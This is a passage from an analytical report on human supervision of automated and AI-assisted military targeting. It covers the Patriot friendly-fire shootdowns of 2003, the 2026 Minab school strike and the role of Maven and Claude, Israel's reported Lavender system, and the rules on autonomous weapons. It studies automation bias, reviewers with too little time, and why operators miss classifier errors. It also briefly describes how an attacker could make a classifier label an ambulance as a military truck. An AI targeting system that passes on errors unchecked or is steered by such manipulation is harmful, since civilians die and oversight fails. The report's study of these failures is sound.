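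It is uncertain whether this crew was in the loop or on the loop. In the British account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. Hawley, however, attributes both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating procedure "largely automatic". In either role, the crew had the same evidence about what the object was.

### An inhuman error from written rules

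Patriot followed criteria that people had written rather than learning from examples, yet it failed much as a neural network does when it labels a snowy field "shovel". Descending towards the radar and not answering IFF (identification friend or foe) queries are signs of a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can show both. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, a mistake that nobody who saw the aircraft would have made.

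The error was inhuman if we count the aircraft itself as the input, but not necessarily if we count the radar data, because a person who saw only the radar track might well have agreed with the computer. This is why the error was so hard to catch despite being absurd. Like a supervisor who sees the word "ostrich" on a screen but not the bus it refers to, the crew saw the computer's classification without seeing the aircraft.

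The crew did not recognize the error before firing. Investigators later diagnosed most of it, partly because people had written the classification criteria. The board could establish which criteria the Tornado had met and judge that they were too broad. If a neural network had classified the aircraft, the board would have had no such list to consult. Even with the list, the diagnosis took over a year and required the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses, and the board found only a probable cause for the IFF failure.

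Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, and in 1992 Hawley had written an unpublished paper warning about automated air defence. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. But according to Hawley, operators' training never included information about the misclassifications. He also notes that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than how many or when, so a crew given such a warning would still not have known which track to doubt.

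### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shooting, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Units put their launchers on standby, which prevented a launch while leaving the rest of the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, a Patriot battery operating this way shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq.

There are two accounts of what went wrong. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the first, from US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

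Hawley traces the shooting to a false ballistic missile track that electromagnetic interference had produced on the radar. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

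According to Central Command, people and machines misidentified an aircraft, while Hawley says the system reported an object where there was none and the aircraft happened to be nearby. Central Command's published summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. Hawley's account offers an explanation, but the public evidence does not establish which account is correct. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these incidents.

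The operators treated the agreement between the two batteries as confirmation. Agreement is reassuring only if the observers are unlikely to make the same mistake, as with error consistency between people and classifiers. Both crews relied on the same kind of system, and each report made the others seem more credible. A sighting by the F/A-18's wingman, or by another source independent of Patriot, would have been a better check.

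Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a third incident, in which nobody was supervising the battery because its crew had left it to operate automatically while they took cover. The radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it, and the F-16 fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board, the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system.

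### Blaming the crews or the design

On one reading, the operators trusted the machine too much and knew too little to question it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, complained of a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". A US Army board of inquiry criticized training that consisted of "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

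The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, although a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced. But the training had not covered the specific threats from Iraq or how to identify false alarms. The crew's trust in the system resembles automation bias, except that they had little other evidence to neglect.

The other reading is that the fault lay in the design of the system and its procedures. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the shootings as one of four military accidents shaped by choices in software development. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. Hawley calls designers' habit of automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to operators "undisciplined automation." He says the Army assumed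 that operators would make up for Patriot's known classification problems but never tested whether they could.

Hawley accepts parts of both readings but warns against blaming the crews, who did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. It had also found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

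The F/A-18 shooting supports the design explanation, at least on Hawley's account. Commanders were by then suspicious enough to demand a second look, but the system fired anyway because the order to prepare was in effect an order to shoot. In the Tornado case, a more sceptical Patriot crew might have waited, but it would have had to risk its life on a doubt that nothing on the screen supported.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and American Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. Yet Iraqi missiles were so scarce that 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were mistakes. Crews who vetoed every launch would have saved three airmen but let nine ballistic missiles through. Vetoing only launches at supposed anti-radiation missiles would have spared the Tornado without letting any of the nine through, because the Tornado was the only target of that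 kind that US crews engaged. Nobody could have known that on the night, though the British board thought the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

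Later changes gave crews better information and more control:

- The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.
- The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software to identify and classify objects better.
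- A new setting called Weapon Safe requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It puts a person back in the loop without the standby arrangement that failed in April 2003.
- Trainers introduced scenarios like the 2003 incidents and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

Weapon Safe prevents unintended launches, but an operator who knew as little as the crew that shot down the Tornado could still approve a mistaken one. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training courses were still not substantially longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of upgraded software, crews kept making similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

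Hawley became less optimistic about supervision itself. Vane had described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for that long, and at suddenly working out what is happening when they have had little part in it. Hawley therefore thinks it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system, and holds that such a system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is inadequately trained. He does not conclude that armies should abandon automation, because people approving each shot could not keep up with a large missile attack.

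The US Navy has since shot down one of its own aircraft after a similar misidentification. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser Gettysburg fired on an F/A-18 that had been falsely identified as an anti-ship missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking Navy ships with missiles at the time. The strike group first saw a sign of trouble when its legal officer noticed the blue marks of friendly aircraft on the supposed missile's track, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

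## The Minab school strike and the review of AI-assisted target lists

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question what its screen showed. A planned bombing campaign allows far more time. Analysts compile target lists over years, and reviewers check them again before the first strike. But on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. By most accounts, American records still listed the building as part of a military base, and the people who reviewed the target relied on those records.

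### The strike and the count of the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) reports that the provincial governor put the strike at 10:45 a.m., an hour after the war's first air strikes. The strike may have come later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a father who reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the attack began.

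Nobody has published a final count of the dead, and the figures in circulation differ by about 20.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| American news reports, March 2026 | At least 165 to at least 175 | Many or most |

The first two figures come from Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, and the third from the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In the last row, the low end of the range comes from Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and the high end from Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The two lowest counts are the most detailed. The prosecutor listed the dead by group,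 including 26 teachers and seven parents, and the UN mission recorded that 15 of the children were six years old.

There is little doubt that the United States fired the missile. It was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States used in this war. Shalev notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged in May that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The government has not directly accepted responsibility. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) reports that President Trump said in late June he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States had done it, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

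The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but by 23 October had not published its findings or said when it would. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military also has a standard three-stage review for its strikes, and in the third stage analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Sources told Egypt Independent that the earlier stages pointed to American responsibility, but that by early July nobody had ordered or begun the third.

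The most detailed official findings so far are therefore those of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, which reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door but doesn't mean that anyone set out to bomb a school. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the news site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as attributing recklessness to the United States because it aimed at the building without properly verifying what it was. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the replies quoted by the Associated Press, they criticize the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission, and do not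 address the evidence.

### An old label and a newer wall

The school building was once inside the naval base's perimeter. According to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The building also gained its own entrance. Public information, including Iranian business listings, identified it as a school.

One American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

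That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The military could therefore have predicted that some entries on a long target list would be out of date, but not which ones.

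The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the image was taken after the wall was built, at about the time the analyst noticed the changes, and may have been recent enough to reveal the mistake. But a reviewer who sees a walled building beside a naval base, labeled as an IRGC facility, has no obvious reason to suspect that it is a school. An older image would have shown that the site had changed, and an internet search would have shown that the building was a school.

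### The checks before the strike

The base at Minab would have been a "deliberate target", one the military selects in advance. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) draws on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign to describe how such targets are usually reviewed. The table combines his account with those of The Decoder and EconoTimes.

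| Check | What it could have caught | What happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny of the target list by military lawyers | A site recorded as a school | The site's record listed a military facility |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | An outdated record | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Anything that looked out of place | Usual practice, but no details are public |
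| Computer comparison of satellite images | The new wall and entrance | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Assessment by civilian-harm specialists | Signs of civilian use | Did not take place, according to Bloomberg |

The image-comparison software was probably the check best suited to finding the wall, but reviewers usually run it only on targets that already look odd to them. So it could not help with a site that looked normal, which is where a reviewer working from an old label most needs help. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information and no older pictures for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target.

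Vetting might have helped, because its purpose is to test the intelligence itself. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Bloomberg linked the absence of the civilian-harm specialists to staff cuts and to decisions about their role. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on preventing civilian casualties, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The shortage of people who can develop and check targets predates these cuts. Shanahan said he could barely find anyone to fill such jobs in 2017, because the military had let the specialism decline during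 two decades of counterterrorism.

### Who or what was to blame

People suspected AI within days, partly because the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude language model the military uses. Albergotti's sources rejected this explanation and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists, who they said had missed the changes or failed to record them. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

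Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in much more information than people and a web search would have turned up the school. A system that searches the web might have found the school, but one that reads only the military's own records would repeat any errors in them.

In Bloomberg's September investigation, sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility and that the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Palantir built this system, which is the part of Maven that officers use to plan strikes. The sources said that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. The system had also cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

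The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* had made a similar claim earlier. It says a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had been on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but it describes AI's overall role as unclear.

The evidence about what each system did is uneven:

- **The official database** held the outdated label. The accounts agree on this, and nobody has publicly disputed it.
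- **The Maven Smart System** recommended the site, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because a person still has to accept a recommendation.
- **Claude** suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Albergotti, by contrast, describes language models in the system as summarizing documents and says they are not yet capable of targeting decisions. Neither account connects Claude with the choice of the school.
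- **Computer vision**, the part of Maven that recognizes objects in images, does not appear in any of these accounts as the source of the mistake.

The two explanations overlap. People failed to correct the record, the software passed it on, and people accepted the result. The remaining dispute is whether staff checked less carefully because the recommendation came from Maven. Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the review, say some did, which would be automation bias. Albergotti's article appeared six months earlier, and his sources described how the process normally works, so they were less well placed to know how much the staff had relied on the software. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the review they described has not been published.

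American forces also made such mistakes before they had Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Crootof thinks bad data probably led to the school strike, and she blames the military's process for choosing targets, whether or not it involved AI. In her view, AI makes a weak process more dangerous by letting the military make mistakes faster and with more confidence.

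David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The other accounts agree that people approved the strikes, which would mean there was a human in the loop at Minab. The approval offered little protection because, as far as anyone has reported, whoever gave it had no information that contradicted the label.

### A mistake that people and software shared

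The school strike does not fit the definition of an inhuman error. The input was an entry for an IRGC facility and an image of a building next to a naval base. A person who looked at it would probably have made the same mistake, and several people apparently did. The case offers no direct evidence about imperceptible features, because no account suggests that a classifier misread the pixels. That could change if the Pentagon publishes its findings.

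The Minab case shows how little a review achieves when the reviewers rely on the same information as the machine. Suppose a target list contains 1,000 sites, and 20 of them have passed into civilian use since anyone last updated the records. A reviewer who checks the list against those same records will catch none of the 20. More reviewers or more time will not help if they all consult the same records.

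Now suppose another reviewer searches public maps and business listings. The search correctly flags 14 of the 20 civilian sites (a 70% hit rate) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 military ones (a 5% false-alarm rate), so somebody has to examine 63 sites closely instead of 1,000. Even a mediocre source of independent evidence helps more here than a very careful second reading of the database.

The immediate cause was unusually easy to diagnose because, as with Patriot's written criteria, investigators could read the database entry and compare it with the facts. Within two weeks of the strike, the New York Times reported that preliminary findings pointed to outdated targeting data. Establishing why none of the checks exposed the error has taken much longer.

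The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, some of which flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an outdated entry can stay there until a person changes it.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Reviewers can also have too little time to use the evidence they have. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data and rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person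 was a man, before authorizing a bombing.

The officers said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people whom Lavender had wrongly marked. Because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, checking a target's sex could expose a mistake only if the person was a woman. If 5 of the 100 were women, a reviewer who made this check perfectly would still approve the 95 men. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the whole list in under six hours.

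The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it is lawful.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but less over the review, because the rules could require an independent examination even if officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. The officers spoke anonymously, and their experience may not have been typical of every unit or stage of the war. But if their account is accurate, the review could not have been the independent examination the military describes, because nobody can weigh the intelligence about a person's affiliation in 20 seconds.

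Crootof expects misidentifications to multiply with Israel's reported use of AI to find targets, because operators tend to interpret ambiguous information in line with their goals and beliefs, and the software supplies many more suspects. The simplest way to catch an image classifier's error is to look at the picture and see, for example, that a bus is not an ostrich. A supervisor checking Lavender's output could not do this, because a photograph of a man does not show whether he belongs to an armed group.

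### What early use of Maven can show

The same difficulty arises when software finds an object correctly and people misjudge what it means. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the leader's compound, but Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

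One of the three men inside, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly reported a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A supervisor asked only to confirm Maven's detection would have been right to accept it, and the men would still have been hit. Catching the error required evidence about who was in the vehicle and why it was there.

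After American air strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show whether Maven mislabelled anything or whether al-Rawi was near a target that it had identified correctly.

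Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern in Somalia. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so he could not compare them individually with strikes that did not. He started instead from the date the software arrived. According to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that was December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase US special forces were using. He found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

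A comparison over time cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed too. In March 2017, the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the United States then carried out more of them. For example, if the number of strikes rises from 10 to 30 and one in five still kills a civilian, the number of strikes that kill civilians rises from 2 to 6, even though each strike is no more likely to do so. Maven might even have prevented some deaths while the total rose.

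The finding counts against any claim that early use of Maven visibly made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. To learn whether Maven's labels contributed to particular deaths, investigators would need to know which strikes it assisted, what output it gave each time and what other evidence the operators had.

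## What a supervisor on the loop could see

No one has reported that a neural network misclassified an image in the Patriot shootings or the Minab strike. Several writers expect human supervisors to miss such errors too, partly because people cannot see what causes them. If they are right, a person on the loop, who can stop an attack but does not approve it, offers little protection against a classifier's inhuman errors.

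### The case for invisibility

The argument has five premises:

1. A classifier can mislabel an object because of a pattern that people cannot see.
2. A supervisor who studies the picture therefore cannot find the cause of the error.
3. A heatmap or other explanation does not reveal the cause either.
4. The supervisor sees the system's output but not the object.
5. The supervisor has too little time to look for other evidence.

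The conclusion is that the supervisor cannot recognize the error, so being able to stop the system is of no use.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, focused mainly on time in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He reasoned that a person who must approve each shot can halt a malfunction after one mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon can repeat the mistake until somebody regains control. Arthur Holland Michel wrote about hidden causes in two reports for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) distinguishes predicting what a system will do from understanding why it does it. *Known Unknowns* (2021) argues that militaries can foresee that problems with data will cause failures, but not what each failure will be.

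Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that a network can fail after a change in its surroundings that a person would expect not to matter. In one of their scenarios, a model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, a system chooses a target using faulty sensors and the operator cannot override it in time.

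*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes closest to the full conclusion. ARI argues that a targeting program trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to detect this.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives three reasons why errors become harder to detect. Automation bias makes people defer to the software, the screen hides where the data came from and how the software processed it, and the faster pace leaves less time for cross-checking. Woodcock and Dorsey, who are legal scholars, are writing about software that recommends targets to people, so their reasons also apply to supervisors in the loop.

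### Recognizing an error without knowing its cause

The image experiments largely support the claims about hidden causes, but those claims are about whether supervisors can diagnose an error, and the conclusion is about whether they can recognize one. A supervisor who sees a bus labelled "tank" can reject the label without knowing what caused the error. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people rejected more of the wrong labels on adversarial images than on unaltered ones.

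The argument therefore holds only if the supervisor cannot see the object or has no time to look. Either problem can hide an error whether or not anyone can tell what caused it. The Patriot crew saw only a symbol, and knowing the written rules behind it would not have shown them that it stood for a Tornado. A clear picture can help a supervisor even if nobody understands the network.

A picture helps a supervisor less when the wrong label is plausible, as it often will be in targeting. An attacker can also choose which wrong label the classifier gives. Someone who wanted an army to attack an ambulance would try to make the classifier label it a military truck of about the same size. Some errors don't show in any picture, which was the difficulty with Lavender.

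Errors are also harder to anticipate when the supervisor can't perceive their cause. The supervisor has to watch every output equally closely, and catching one error doesn't help predict where the next will be.

### A supervisor with a picture and one with a symbol

An example with invented figures illustrates how much the display matters. A system makes 1,000 identifications, 20 of them wrong. One supervisor sees a clear image of each object, catches 75% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct identifications. Another sees only a symbol for each object, so has no basis for judging the identifications and rejects 10% of them at random.

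| | Clear image | Symbol only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Correct identifications rejected, out of 980 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 13% | 2% |
| Errors among accepted identifications | 5 of 887 (0.6%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |

Among the identifications that the second supervisor accepts, 2% are wrong, the same share as before anyone checked them. This supervisor prevents a few mistaken attacks only by rejecting correct identifications at the same rate as wrong ones. The first supervisor is much more useful but also rejects 98 correct identifications. Those rejections could be disastrous if the objects are incoming missiles, but if they are buildings on a list for next week, each rejection may mean only that somebody looks again.

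Now suppose the system also fails to detect 80 real targets and so never displays them. The first supervisor still catches 75% of the wrong identifications, but that is only 15 of the system's 100 errors.

Omissions can endanger civilians as well. If the software correctly marks a military truck but misses the bus parked beside it, a supervisor who sees only a close-up of the truck will find nothing wrong. Catching that error requires a wider view and someone assigned to search it.

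### When the outputs come too fast

In the example, the first supervisor examines all 1,000 images. With time for only 400, chosen at random, the supervisor would see about 8 of the 20 errors and catch 6. A supervisor in the loop can hold the other 600 classifications until there is time to check them, but with a supervisor on the loop they take effect without review, including about 12 errors.

According to Woodcock and Dorsey, the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. One person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Giving each target a minute would take about 17 people working without a break, and a minute is far too short to establish what a building is used for. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours in the early phases of recent operations, or roughly 52 an hour.

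*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions. According to the paper, it remains unclear how much human oversight the AI-assisted parts of targeting received in the Iran war. Some of those parts, such as estimating harm to bystanders, involve no label that a supervisor could compare with a picture.

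Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 were also concerned about pace. They told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for what appears to be the same hearing, lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutes.

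The commission's record includes a New York Times article from August about a drone guided entirely by AI that killed three Ukrainians. If nobody is watching a drone in flight, its operators have to deal with possible errors before they launch it.

### What the American directive asks of operators

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the policy in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.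 The provisions described here come from the 2023 text.

The directive defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further input but that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator of such a weapon is on the loop. The table shows which of a supervisor's tasks the main requirements help with.

| Requirement | What it helps with |
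|---|---|
| The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No particular task, because the directive does not define the appropriate level |
| "Relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources | Diagnosis, though these people need not include the operator |
| The display gives clear feedback on the system's status | Recognizing a breakdown, but not necessarily a wrong label |
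| Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Intervening once somebody has recognized an error |
| Training covers the system's limitations in realistic conditions | Anticipation |
| The military monitors changes in the environment, the data and how units use the system | Anticipation, but not of errors on particular targets |

None of these requirements expressly gives the operator a view of the object or any other independent evidence. A screen showing only symbols could satisfy the display rules if trained operators understood it. The directive lets the officials reviewing a weapon decide whether appropriate human judgement requires a picture.

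The training requirement addresses a gap in what Patriot operators learned before 2003, but it helps less with errors caused by features humans cannot perceive. An instructor can tell operators that these errors happen, and perhaps how often, but not what to look out for.

The directive also relies on supervision in the situations that leave the least time for it. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that target only objects and defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, but they must still meet the ordinary testing requirements. The exemption is understandable, because a crew cannot discuss each missile in a large attack. But it means that operators' ability to stop a weapon helps justify a lighter review even if they seldom have time to recognize an error.

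Another rule limits harm even if nobody recognizes an error. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. A weapon that mistakes buses for tanks can then attack them only within that time and area.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong by this report's definitions, because the directive explicitly allows weapons that attack without further input from an operator. In a June letter to Congress, ARI (2026) argued that federal law does not clearly forbid AI-enabled weapons from attacking people without real human control.

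### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it is doubtful how far its rules cover software that draws up target lists. CSIS argues that software belongs under the directive if it can select and attack targets by commanding weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would go further and require guidelines for programs that recommend or influence attacks, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

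Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. An AI planner may consider the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the AI reaches a decision. A supervisor who replaces a planning team may therefore lose several independent judgements as well as an explanation of the decision.

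The Senate's version of the defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill does not say what that judgement would look like, so if it became law, a supervisor who sees only a symbol might still meet the requirement.

An older legal duty does more to help supervisors recognize misclassifications. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Woodcock and Dorsey also cite the Pentagon's law of war manual on such precautions. This duty concerns the target, so an attacker cannot satisfy it merely by confirming that the software is working normally. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that as fast operations become routine, commanders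 and lawyers will consider less and less checking feasible.

### What the Red Cross recommends

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

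The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would mainly ensure that commanders can anticipate a weapon's effects, which they may be able to do without knowing how its classifier works. For example, if tests showed that a system misidentifies 2% of vehicles, a commander could estimate how many errors to expect but not which vehicles they would involve. Whether that counts as sufficient understanding is debatable, and the answer should depend on what else is in the area.

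Effective supervision and timely intervention imply recognition, because nobody can intervene in time without noticing that something is wrong. The ICRC's position does not specify what the supervisor must see. It also recommends limiting the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and restricting use to places without civilians. Such limits can make recognition unnecessary, since a supervisor doesn't need to notice that a weapon mistakes buses for tanks if it operates only where there are no buses.

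### Whom explanations are for

Both the ICRC and the American directive ask for systems that people can explain. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood questions how much this would achieve. He argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so explainable AI is irrelevant to them, and that most of the rest use AI simple enough to explain easily. For opaque systems, he thinks explanations are far more useful to the people who design and repair them than to those who operate them in combat.

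Wood also warns that explanations can do harm, because operators may assume that an explainable system is unlikely to make mistakes and so pay less attention to working well with it. He considers good teamwork between people and machines more important than explainability. He objects to exaggerated expectations of explainable AI in the military, not to explainable AI itself.

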